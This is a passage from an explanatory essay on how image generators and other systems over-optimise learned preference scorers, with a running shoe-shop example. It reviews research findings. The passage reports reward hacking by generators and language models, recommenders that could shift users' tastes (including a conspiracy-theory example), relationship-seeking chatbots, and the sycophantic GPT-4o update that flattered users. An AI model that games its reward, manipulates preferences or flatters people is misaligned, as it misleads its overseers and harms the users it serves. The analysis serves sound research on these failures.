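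Conditioning on a like also limits how much more likely any image can become. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies each image's probability by P(like | image)/P(like). If a user likes a quarter of the images in the original distribution, no image can become more than four times as likely.

REBECA weakens this limit by using guidance, which exaggerates the difference between what the model draws for this user and what it draws in general. At strength ω, the model draws images roughly in proportion to

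p₀(x) × P(like | x)^(1+ω).

Without guidance, an image with a 90% chance of being liked gets 1.5 times the weight of one with a 60% chance. At Patron and colleagues' setting of ω = 10, it gets about 86 times the weight. The system therefore still favours images that the person is predicted to like, even though it doesn't search for the maximum. As Patron and colleagues raised ω from 3.5 to 10, predicted liking rose and the distance from real photographs fell. Beyond 10, predicted liking levelled off and the distance grew.

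Patron and colleagues could not ask the original raters about the new images, so they trained another model to predict each user's likes. This model gave the images much higher scores when they were paired with the users they were made for than when they were shuffled among users. The difference was almost six standard deviations, which is strong evidence that the images differ from user to user. It is weaker evidence that the users would like them, because this model was trained on the same collection of ratings as REBECA and analyses images with the same kind of network. A shop like Kang and colleagues', with about six reviews per customer, would also have far less data to learn from.

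The search can also use a model only to rule images out. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) shows how to do this within DAS, using log(1 − g) as the score, where g is the estimated probability that an image is unwanted. Setting α to 1 multiplies each image's probability by 1 − g before rescaling. If 1 − g averages one half over ordinary output, rescaling at most doubles the probability of any image. A shop could use this method to avoid the kinds of shoe a customer has refused without claiming to know her favourite.

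### Making the scorer more cautious

The shop can lower an image's score when that score is uncertain, instead of restricting the search. One way is to use an ensemble, which is a set of scorers trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting weights. The search can then maximise their average score, their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for differences between their scores.

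Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these options on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a larger gold model in place of people. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members almost eliminated over-optimisation under best-of-n. Under reinforcement learning, these methods reduced over-optimisation, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it.

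The benefit depends on how much the members' errors differ. If each error has a variance of 1 and any two have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of N scorers has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

Averaging five scorers reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single scorer if their errors are independent, and to 0.6 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the earlier example, the best of 64 images by a single scorer was 1.66 points better than average in true preference. Five scorers would raise this to 2.14 with independent errors, but only to 1.85 with a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, an unlimited number of scorers would raise it only to 1.91.

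Penalising disagreement between scorers can't remove a shared error either. Suppose the shop trains five scorers on the heel-height data from the earlier example, each fits a straight line, and the slopes have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Subtracting twice the standard deviation gives a score of 0.56z, which still rises without limit as z increases. The search would climb past the customer's favourite height at z = 1, as before.

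Now suppose that one of the five has learned the correct curve, z − z²/2, and the other four give 0.7z. The average of the five scores peaks at z = 3.8, where the shoe is far worse than the original, but the lowest score peaks at z = 1. One member that correctly scores bad designs lower than the others do can therefore be enough if the search uses the lowest score. The drawback is that a single member can also block a good design by scoring it too low.

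Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking in language models but did not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made the same mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, than when they differed only in the final stage. Training five small scorers on top of one shared image network would probably bring the smaller benefit.

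Conservative training builds the caution into one scorer. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) use gradient ascent during training to find designs that the current model rates highly. They then add a term to the training penalty:

c × (average score of the designs found by the search − average score of the designs in the data).

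The scorer can reduce this term by lowering its scores for designs that the search tends to find, so the next search is less likely to leave the data. For the shop, this would lower the scores of 25-centimetre heels without anyone having to rate them. It would also lower the scores of new designs that the customer would love, since nobody has rated those either. If the generator's images all have slightly smeared edges, the scorer might learn to mark down smeared edges instead of unusual heels.

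### Stopping early

The easiest limit to apply is to stop the search after a set number of steps, as Eyring and colleagues do with ReNO. The number is hard to choose because a shop has no gold score to show when true preference has peaked.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from the score alone. To apply the rule to images, we can treat a generator as a list of probabilities, one for each possible image. The average score and the average true preference are then linear functions of that list. Once their means are subtracted, the score S and the true preference U can be drawn as arrows with an angle θ between them.

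Suppose the system changes the probabilities in a direction that makes an angle a with S. If a + θ is less than 90°, the direction is less than 90° from U as well, so true preference must rise along with the score. Training should therefore stop when a reaches 90° − θ, which is when

gain in average score ÷ distance moved = ‖S‖ sin θ,

where ‖S‖ is the length of the arrow for S. At first, the system can shift probability directly along S, and each unit of distance gains the full ‖S‖. Later, the lowest-scoring images have no probability left to give up, and each unit gains less. If θ is 30°, training should stop when the gain falls to half of ‖S‖. If θ is 60°, it should stop as soon as the gain falls to 87%.

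The rule guarantees that true preference doesn't fall only if the shop knows an upper limit for θ. The cosine of θ is the correlation between S and U over all possible images, counted equally. Estimating θ would require knowing how well the scorer predicts the customer's reactions to images unlike those she has rated, which is much of what the shop was unsure about. The rule is also cautious, because it stops as soon as any possible U within the limit would begin to fall, even if the customer's own preference would keep rising.

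The proof applies to changes in the probabilities of images but not to changes in a latent code, because the score is seldom a linear function of the code. Even in the heel-height example, where the score is linear, it rises by the same amount at every step, so a rule to stop when the gain slows would never end the search.

A penalty can act much like a stopping rule. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty increased the small scorer's reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early, like using a larger β, would give a better match to the prompt and a lower score. Anyone who proposes a new penalty should therefore compare it with the same search stopped earlier, at an equal score.

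### Which causes of failure the limits can address

The limits address different causes of a misleading score, so it makes sense to combine them. For example, a shop could rank ordinary images by the lowest score each one gets from any model in an ensemble, then pick at random from the top 2%.

| Limit | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on improbable noise | Images from noise that the generator never learned to handle | Overrated images from ordinary noise |
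| Penalty on changes to the image | Images unlike the generator's usual output | Shortcuts that ordinary images already contain |
| Sampling, quantilizers and conditioning | Selection of extreme errors, and loss of variety | Errors that are common among ordinary images |
| Ensemble of scorers | Errors and shortcuts that only some members have learned | Errors that all members share |
| Conservative training | High scores for designs unlike the data | Shortcuts within the data |
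| Early stopping | Any harm that grows as the search continues | Harm from the first few steps |

Keeping the search near the generator's usual output can also preserve things that the score omits, if ordinary images contain them. For example, most ordinary pictures for the prompt "fly" show a fly, so a search that stays close to them will usually keep the fly. This limit doesn't preserve qualities such as comfort, because pictures don't show them.

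None of these limits corrects labels that measure something other than what people want. If brown boots sold well last winter because they were half price, five scorers trained on those sales will all give brown boots higher scores. Images of brown boots are also ordinary and come from ordinary noise, so neither penalty prevents them. A smaller α or a shorter search will only reduce how far the result shifts towards brown.

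## Does asking the person again solve the problem?

New judgements from the customer can correct some mistakes that limiting the search cannot. For example, she may have seemed to like brown boots when she really liked half-price boots. The shop can drop the scorer and let her judge the images herself, or retrain the scorer on her opinions of the images the search produced. Both approaches help in tests. But she will answer only a limited number of questions, and seeing tailored pictures for months may change the taste the shop is trying to learn.

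### Breeding pictures by eye

In interactive evolution, a person chooses among images, and a program varies the chosen ones to make the next set. Riviere, Teytaud and colleagues (2019), in *Inspirational adversarial image generation*, applied it to a GAN whose code has 512 entries. Their method, HEVOL (Human in the EVOlution Loop), starts with every entry at zero and repeats these steps:

1. The program makes 27 copies of the current code. In each copy, every entry has a 1 in 512 chance of changing to a new random number, and the program tries again if none has changed.
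2. It draws the 27 new images and the current one.
3. The user picks the best five, and may pick the same image more than once.
4. The program averages the five chosen codes to make the new current code.

In one test, the user tried to recreate the face in a photograph. Three attempts took five, six and seven rounds, or about three minutes. For clothes, the user worked from instructions such as "sportswear". Averaging worked badly there, so the user picked a single image in each round and saw 61 images in total. Riviere and colleagues showed the results as examples but did not test whether people liked the clothes.

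A copy typically differs from the current code in only one or two entries, so after six rounds no more than about fifty of the 512 entries have moved from zero. Randomly drawn codes never have so many zeros. A scorer might be badly wrong about images from these codes, but a person sees each finished image and can reject it.

Riviere and colleagues also found a case where the method that scored best did not produce the image people thought was the closest match. They used several automatic methods to imitate photographs of clothes, then asked people which result looked most like the original. L-BFGS, a gradient method, generally did best on their similarity measure, but people chose its image only 11.7% of the time. They chose the image from one evolutionary method 41.2% of the time, although such methods did worse on the measure. With faces, the gradient methods did best. The researchers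 suggest that evolutionary methods tend to settle on broad peaks, where small changes to the code have little effect.

### Sliders through the latent space

Choosing among separate images ignores everything that lies between them. Chong, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search*, let people explore the gaps. The screen shows four images, each with a slider, and the program draws the image for the blended code

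z_b = (s₁z₁ + s₂z₂ + s₃z₃ + s₄z₄)/(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄),

where each s is a slider's position. With the brown boot's slider at 3, the red boot's at 1 and the others at 0, the code lies a quarter of the way from brown to red. The four codes enclose a three-dimensional slice of the latent space. The user looks for the best image in that slice and presses "next", and the program keeps this image and adds three new ones to define another slice. The user can also paint on the picture, erase a region or mark a region to keep.

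Users usually needed between one and three rounds. In a timing test with three participants, a round took 17.2 seconds with one slider and 53.4 seconds with four. Eight people tried to reproduce photographs of faces using both the sliders and iGAN, an earlier system in which users draw what they want. The sliders took less time, and 77% of the fifty crowdworkers who compared the results preferred the slider images as a match for the photograph.

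Involving a person in the search can't make up for a weak generator. When a user painted purple hair, which the generator could not draw, the search produced neither purple hair nor a recognisable face.

### Choosing the next question

Chong and colleagues pick their new images by preferential Bayesian optimisation, which adapts Bayesian optimisation to people who can choose but can't give a number. The program models the user's satisfaction, f, as a hidden function of the code. If she chooses image w from a set, the model gives that choice the probability

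P(w) = e^(f(w)) / (sum of e^(f(j)) over every image j in the set),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula when there are only two images. As in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the model gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each untried code. The program then looks for the code with the highest expected improvement,

average of max(f(z) − f_best, 0),

where f_best is the satisfaction with the best image so far. Suppose the model predicts that one boot will be 0.2 better than the current best, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It predicts that another will be 0.3 worse, with a standard deviation of 1. The expected improvements are about 0.20 and 0.27, so the program shows her the second boot.

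*PrefGen* (2023) uses a more restrictive model, in which a user likes an image less the further its attributes are from her ideal. If she picks a 5-centimetre heel over a 9-centimetre one, her ideal is probably below 7 centimetres, and each answer narrows the range. The preference score in this model always has a peak, unlike the weighted sum in Kang and colleagues' scorer. But the number of questions needed grows quickly with the number of attributes. *SwipeGANSpace* (2024) therefore searches only along the directions that change a GAN's pictures most, and has the user compare images by swiping.

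In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues tested MultiBO, a system that shows the user four images in each of 50 rounds and lets them choose one or more. The noise in their diffusion model has about 16,000 entries, too many to search with so few answers, so MultiBO instead searches over a small set of shifts, stretches and bends that it applies to features inside the network. Users steered an image towards a given target, and 30 other volunteers then picked the two results closest to it.

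| Search method | What guided it | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBO | A person | 70.8% |
| MultiBO | LPIPS, an automatic measure of difference from the target | 31.8% |
| DEMON, a search over noise | A person | 15.6% |
| DNO | PickScore | 5.4% |
| DAS | PickScore | 0.5% |

DNO and DAS had no information about the target, so their low rates are weak evidence against them. The comparison with the LPIPS-guided search is fairer, but the person-guided search finished closer to the target even on LPIPS itself, at 0.55 compared with 0.59 (lower is closer). Part of the person's advantage must therefore come from a more successful search rather than from LPIPS being a poor proxy.

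In the same experiment, an aesthetic predictor, rather than a person, guided DNO and DAS. They reached aesthetic scores of about 7.7, but their ImageReward scores averaged −0.98 and −1.23 respectively. The person-guided images averaged 6.67 for aesthetics and 0.89 on ImageReward. DAS was designed to prevent over-optimisation, so this result suggests that its protection depends on the settings and the task.

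Most of these tests gave the user a target to match, which makes success easy to measure. A shopper rarely has an exact boot in mind, and her idea may change as she looks. The results are good evidence that people can steer a generator towards a picture they are shown, but weaker evidence that they would end up with something they like.

### Retraining the scorer on its own results

Most customers would lose patience with fifty rounds of questions about one pair of boots. The shop can instead let the scorer guide the search, show the customer the results, and retrain the scorer with her answers included. In the heel-height example, the scorer rated the shoe from step 6 above the one from step 3, although she would usually choose the earlier shoe. About 85 choices between the two would give the shop a four-in-five chance of detecting her preference. A scorer that can represent a curve could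 then learn that heels can be too high, which it would not have learned from more purchases of ordinary shoes.

However, her answers cover only the images she has seen. Suppose the scorer also slightly overrates thick soles. A search that can move only a limited distance increases the score most by raising the heel, so it leaves the soles almost unchanged. After retraining, thickening the soles increases the score most, and the next search produces platform boots, which she has never judged. Underrating a feature can last even longer. If the scorer wrongly gives red boots low scores, the search never produces any, so she cannot correct the error. Choosing images by expected improvement helps, because it sometimes selects a code with a low predicted score and a large uncertainty.

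The best-documented case of repeated retraining comes from language models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds, in which a gold model of 7 billion parameters stood in for people. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model chose the better answer to each. The researchers then trained a new scorer on these choices and optimised the language model against it for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences.

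Training on the judgements from all four rounds worked best, partly because it gave the last scorer four times as much data as the first. But scorers trained only on the latest round's judgements also did much better than the first scorer, with no more data, so it matters which outputs the judge sees as well as how many.

The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the scorer's scores diverged again from the gold model's once the language model had moved far enough from the answers the gold model had judged. This fits the idea that each search finds new errors in the scorer beyond the latest data.

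Restarting from the original language model in every round also helped. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, the model failed to recover from over-optimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. A search over latent codes avoids this problem if it starts from new random codes each time, because the generator never changes.

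No fixed number of rounds is guaranteed to be enough. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem from 2020 that gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a single scorer. One condition is that a small change in the scorer causes only a small change in the outputs, and optimisation can easily violate it. For example, if a brown boot scores 5.0 and a red one 4.9, lowering the brown boot's score by 0.2 switches the result from brown to red. Even a scorer that has stopped changing and is right about everything the search produces could be wrong about other boots.

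A shop would also struggle to collect a thousand judgements per round from one customer. It could pool many customers' judgements to retrain the network that describes the images, but the fifty numbers that describe her taste would still depend on her judgements alone.

### Tired, hurried and uncertain judges

Showing the person more images in each round helps only up to a point. Rajagopalan and colleagues found that the match improved from 0.68 on LPIPS (lower is closer) with two images per round to 0.55 with four and 0.54 with six, then worsened to 0.64 with ten. With only two images, each answer carries less information. They attribute the worse result with ten to the difficulty of choosing among so many. *SwipeGANSpace* similarly describes sliders and editing tools as mentally tiring.

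Choices also become less informative as the search succeeds, because the remaining images are almost equally good. Detecting a preference with 80% probability takes about 34 choices if the images differ by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and about 3,100 if they differ by 0.1. Using a model that allows for noisy answers prevents one careless click from being treated as a firm preference, but the extra choices are still necessary. Rajagopalan and colleagues saw their search stall when the images looked equally good or equally bad.

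Answers can also be consistent but too hasty. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) argues that companies usually collect preferences about chatbots from single interactions, when a chatbot that seeks a relationship with the user seems most appealing. What people prefer then may not benefit them later. Similarly, a striking boot could win a three-second comparison and bore its owner within a month. Retraining on quick choices brings the scorer closer to her immediate taste, but not necessarily to U. Asking her again after a week would measure U better but would yield far fewer answers.

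### When the pictures change the person

All of this assumes that the customer's taste doesn't change while the shop learns it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommender designed to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to change users' preferences. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, perhaps because more content suits them, and a strong taste can produce more engagement than a mild one. Suppose the shop's generator draws excellent trainers and mediocre boots. The shop can raise its future scores by drawing better boots, or by showing her trainers until she prefers them. If it keeps retraining the scorer on her choices, the scorer will predict them well and the gap between S and U will close in both cases, but in the second case it will close because U changed.

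A single search with a fixed scorer has no such incentive, because her future reactions aren't part of its objective. Her preferences may still change as a side effect. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that optimised only for users' immediate reactions pushed their preferences towards one kind of content, though less strongly than one that planned ahead.

They measure the change by valuing what the user chose in two ways, with the tastes she has now, u, and with "safe" tastes, u_safe, that she might otherwise have had:

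D = sum over time of the average of (u · x − u_safe · x),

where x describes the chosen item. If a gold boot is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.3 with her safe tastes, choosing it adds 0.6 to D. One candidate for the safe tastes is those she would have developed by seeing random items, which they call natural preference shifts. Penalising departures from safe tastes reduced the unwanted changes while still producing engagement. But the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence real recommenders have.

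People often welcome a change in their tastes. A customer might learn to enjoy bold colours by looking at them for a month, but a shop that relied only on her first six purchases would keep offering her brown boots like the ones she used to buy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty may discourage harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is hard to say which changes to a person's preferences are welcome. In one example, a system can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first step at −100, but once he has changed, he values each further step at +100. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur will change him. Judging every step by his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob starts as a conspiracy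 theorist, the same rule keeps him one.

The numbers alone can't show whether the influence is desirable, because it can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count, and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious, often to the point of recommending that the system do nothing. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life if he took it up. An assistant that encourages him acts on his current preferences but against the ones he would have as a poet.

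*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline. The shop could approximate that baseline by showing some customers only the ordinary catalogue, and ask all customers to choose between the same pairs of shoes every few months. Comparing the two groups would show roughly how much the shop's pictures had changed people's choices. But the ordinary catalogue shapes taste too, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. The shop could also ask the customer whether she is glad of the change, but her answer would come from the taste its pictures had helped form.

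## Does the same failure appear in other generative systems?

High scores also diverge from real quality in molecule design, in image generators retrained to please a scorer, and in chatbots trained on their users' ratings. The causes vary, and so does how far the damage spreads. Molecule design is closest to the shop's problem, because chemists also searched latent codes for high predicted scores, a year before Kang and colleagues did so for clothes.

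### Codes that decode to nothing

Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules*, trained a variational autoencoder on 250,000 drug-like molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text (methane is "C"). Its encoder network turns each molecule into a code of 196 numbers, and its decoder network, which corresponds to G, turns the code back into text. They then fitted a statistical model to predict a molecule's quality from its code, and searched for codes with high predicted quality. They defined quality as five times a standard measure of drug-likeness, minus a measure of how hard the molecule is to make. Starting from molecules in the bottom tenth for quality, the search found better molecules than random sampling or a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines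 molecules.

A badly drawn shoe is still a picture, but a line of SMILES with a bracket missing describes no molecule at all. Gómez-Bombarelli and colleagues warned that the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder may contain large "dead areas" where every code decodes to an invalid string. They added noise to the codes during training so that the decoder would learn to handle more of the space. Even then, only about 74% of randomly chosen codes produced a valid molecule within 1,000 attempts. (The decoder picks each character partly at random, so one code can give several strings.)

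Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, tested whether the search was heading for those areas. They altered the codes of training molecules by about 1%, 10% or 50% and tried to decode each altered code 500 times. Larger alterations gave fewer valid molecules, and the codes that Bayesian optimisation chose gave the fewest. Far from the training data, the decoder often produced methane, written "C" in SMILES, perhaps because "C" is the most common SMILES character.

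Their remedy was to train a second network to predict whether a code will decode properly, and to choose the next code by

expected improvement × probability of decoding properly.

A code with an expected improvement of 0.5 and a 10% chance of decoding then ranks below one with an expected improvement of 0.2 and a 90% chance. The share of chosen codes that gave "drug-like" molecules rose from under 5% to over 80%, but "drug-like" meant only a valid string of more than five characters, and the new search found only slightly more distinct molecules than the old one. The improvement in the molecules' quality is better evidence. On the three measures tested, the average molecule rose from the 36th, 14th and 11th percentiles of the training data to the 92nd, 72nd and 79th.

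Limiting the search raised its score in these drug experiments, whereas limits on an image search usually lower it. Without the limit, the search wasted most of its effort on codes that could not be decoded. The scores came from fixed formulas rather than a scorer trained on people's choices, so the failure lay mainly in the generator, as it did when Tang and colleagues' points left their ring.

One of the formulas was also wrong. Its score rises without limit as a molecule dissolves more readily in oil than in water, although chemists want that property to stay within a range. Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato acknowledge this and used the formula only to compare their results with earlier work. A search that follows it fails in the same way as one that keeps raising the heel.

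### Is the search to blame, or the scorer?

A learned scorer adds another possibility, that a molecule scores well only with the particular scorer that guided the search. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, designed an experiment to detect this. They used three sets of molecules, each labelled active or inactive against one protein, and split each set into two similar halves. They trained three scorers:

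- an optimisation scorer, trained on the first half, which guided the search
- a model control, trained on the same half from a different random seed
- a data control, trained on the second half.

Each scorer was a random forest, and its score was the fraction of the forest's decision trees that classified a molecule as active. The three scorers were about equally accurate, but during the search the optimisation score rose well above both control scores, which at times fell. This happened with all three search methods, one of which searched a latent space. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search was exploiting quirks of the scorer being optimised and its training data, and advised chemists to stop the search when the control scores stop rising.

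Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced the result but disputed the explanation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical relatives of those molecules to get smoother estimates, and found that the scorers disagreed on this enlarged set before any search. Among the molecules that the optimisation scorer rated highest, the average difference between its score and the data control score was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the protein EGFR, even molecules with optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules of exactly the same kind would therefore also show a large gap.

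Selection alone produces such a gap, because the candidates with the highest scores tend to be ones whose scores are too high, as in the example of the best of 64 images. The controls may not share those errors. The small size of the datasets made this worse, as each had 667 to 842 molecules, with as few as 40 active.

Langevin and colleagues then calculated the range where control scores should fall if the search did nothing but raise the optimisation score, and the observed control scores stayed within it. This test is lenient because the range covers 95% of individual molecules, so an average can drift far before leaving it. They claim only that their explanation is sufficient, and accept that the search may also exploit quirks.

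They then built two tasks on which the scorers agreed from the start. For one, they paired similar molecules and put one from each pair in each half. For the other, they used forests with more trees, each less able to memorise single molecules. The gap almost disappeared. But they also started the searches from molecules like those the scorers had learned from, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a much larger database. We therefore can't tell how much of the change came from better scorers and how much from a better starting point.

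Even when the scorers agreed, the molecules could be bad. One search method produced strings of repeated nitrogen rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which all three scorers rated highly but no medicinal chemist would want. Langevin and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, a later review, still lists spurious correlations in the scorer, loss of variety and molecules that are hard to make among the risks of optimising for a score.

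Given this dispute, the shop could run a simple test by training two scorers on separate halves of its data and checking whether they agree about the items that either one rates highest. If they don't, the item that any search selects will depend on which scorer guided it. The test would be difficult with data like that of Kang and colleagues, who had about six reviews per customer, because each scorer would get only about three.

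### Training the generator to please the scorer

A company can also leave the codes random and adjust the generator's weights until its ordinary output scores well. Lampinen, So and colleagues (2017), in *Improving image generative models with human interactions*, did this with a GAN that drew small pictures of mountains and coasts. They imagined a website that measures how often visitors respond well to each picture, trained a scorer on 1,000 pictures with their response rates, and then changed the weights of G to raise the average over random codes of

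log D(G(z)) + 1000·S(G(z)).

Kang and colleagues' objective also combines realism with preference, but their search changes one code and not the weights.

Lampinen and colleagues used simulated rather than real visitors. They calculated the visitors' responses with formulas, some based on colour and some on the activity of units in an image classifier. In one test, the response was higher for pictures with one colour on the left and another on the right, such as red and green. The generator learned mostly to remove the third colour, blue. If all three colours begin equally strong everywhere, the response is 0.58 out of 1. Removing blue raises it to 0.71, which closes nearly a third of the gap to the maximum without moving any red to the left or green to the right.

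The response rose for most formulas, but by less for those using the classifier's later layers, which respond to more complex features. Lampinen and colleagues said that in such cases they could not tell whether the pictures had become better or "just more adversarial". A picture optimised for the unit that detects magpies would almost certainly not look more like a magpie to a person. The pictures also became less varied. Retraining the scorer on the new pictures and repeating the process gave smaller gains for an early layer and worsened many of the results for the last layer.

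Two methods from 2023 applied this kind of training to diffusion models. DDPO, from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* by Black, Janner and colleagues, treats each denoising step as a decision and makes the decisions that led to high scores more likely, so it works with a query-only scorer. DRaFT, from *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* by Clark, Vicol and colleagues, sends the scorer's gradient back through the last few denoising steps to the weights. Both methods over-optimised. Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for showing a requested number of animals, as judged by a model that can read text in images, and the generator learned to write something resembling the number on the picture. DRaFT's generators sometimes lost variety and produced patterns peculiar to the scorer. According to Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning is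 somewhat less prone to over-optimisation than following the gradient but needs many more images, and DDPO relied on stopping early.

### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work builds on Flow-GRPO, a 2025 method that applies group relative policy optimisation, a technique from language models, to flow models. The program draws a group of images for one prompt and gives each an advantage,

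A_i = (S_i − average S in the group) / (standard deviation of S in the group).

It then changes the weights to make images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, using a KL penalty to keep the generator near its starting point.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences in score. Suppose four images score 0.299, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.301. The standard deviation is about 0.0007, so the best and worst images have advantages of 1.41 and −1.41. Four images that scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 would have the same advantages. A difference that is probably noise therefore affects the weights as much as a real one, and training follows any small bias in the scorer.

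In one study, researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, a widely used public generator, against several scorers. They measured how well the images followed their prompts using UniGenBench, a 600-prompt benchmark in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judges the images.

| Training | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
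| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Training on HPSv2 made the images garish and less faithful to their prompts, yet three scorers not used in training all rated them higher, so checking the images with those scorers would not have revealed the problem. Training on UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a larger vision-language model, made the images unnaturally dark while its scores kept rising.

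Pref-GRPO replaces the score with a win rate. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This method did best on every measure in the table, but the explanation is open to doubt. If the judge ranks four nearly identical images consistently, their win rates are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0, so tiny differences between images still produce large differences in reward. The judge was also a different model from the other scorers, writing out its reasoning first, and it may simply have been harder to exploit.

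Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested the scorers directly in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with one good image and one with an obvious fault, such as a duplicated limb or a bent tennis racket. Existing scorers rated the good image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, counting ties as half. HPS, the family that includes HPSv2, did so 53% of the time, and the aesthetic predictor 42%, below the 50% expected by chance.

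They also trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, which generates an image piece by piece instead of by denoising. GPT-4o graded the results.

| Generator and training | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (1 billion weights), untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Smaller, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Larger (7 billion weights), untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Larger, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
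| Larger, HPS and an object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| Larger, HPS and a fault detector | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

"Untrained" here means not trained on a scorer. HPS improved the smaller generator in every respect but made the larger one less realistic. The smaller one's images were so poor that almost any change towards what people like improved them, whereas the larger one was already past the point where HPS was a good guide. A scorer that is safe to optimise with one generator can therefore be harmful with its successor. Adding an object detector improved all three grades, although Hong and colleagues still found garish colours and deformed objects. Their own fault detector, tuned on about 200 images, raised realism most but lost some of the gain in aesthetics.

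Two generators with the same score can also differ considerably in quality. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trains a generator with an adversarial reward, which changes along with the generator. This method and Flow-GRPO both reached 91% accuracy at drawing legible text, but images from the adversarial method won 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics.

Researchers still disagree about the main cause. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one group that blames the sampler, because a scorer can treat leftover noise as fine texture. Others blame the scorer's training, and still others blame training on the generator's own fresh output, which can reinforce each exploit. These accounts are compatible, since noisy sampling or an inflated advantage can lead a generator to exploit a flaw only if the scorer already has one.

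Latent search differs from changing the generator's weights in two ways. The shop can throw away a picture spoiled by an over-optimised code, whereas over-optimised weights affect every customer until the company goes back to an earlier copy. Changing the weights also allows pictures that the original generator could not have produced from any code. Kang and colleagues' search adjusted 100 numbers, while the larger Janus-Pro has 7 billion. Eyring and colleagues tried both approaches with the same scorers on the same generator and got better results from changing the noise.

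One disadvantage of latent search is that the flaws it exploits can be harder to notice. Training a generator against the preference score has to raise the average over thousands of prompts, so it favours changes that work for nearly all of them, such as brighter colours, which are easy to notice. A latent search optimises a single image, so it can exploit a flaw in the score that affects only that image.

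### The chatbot that flattered its users

Language models have no image code to search, but companies train the models' weights on learned scorers in much the same way. Gao and colleagues first measured the over-optimisation curve on language models. The best-known failure in a public product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

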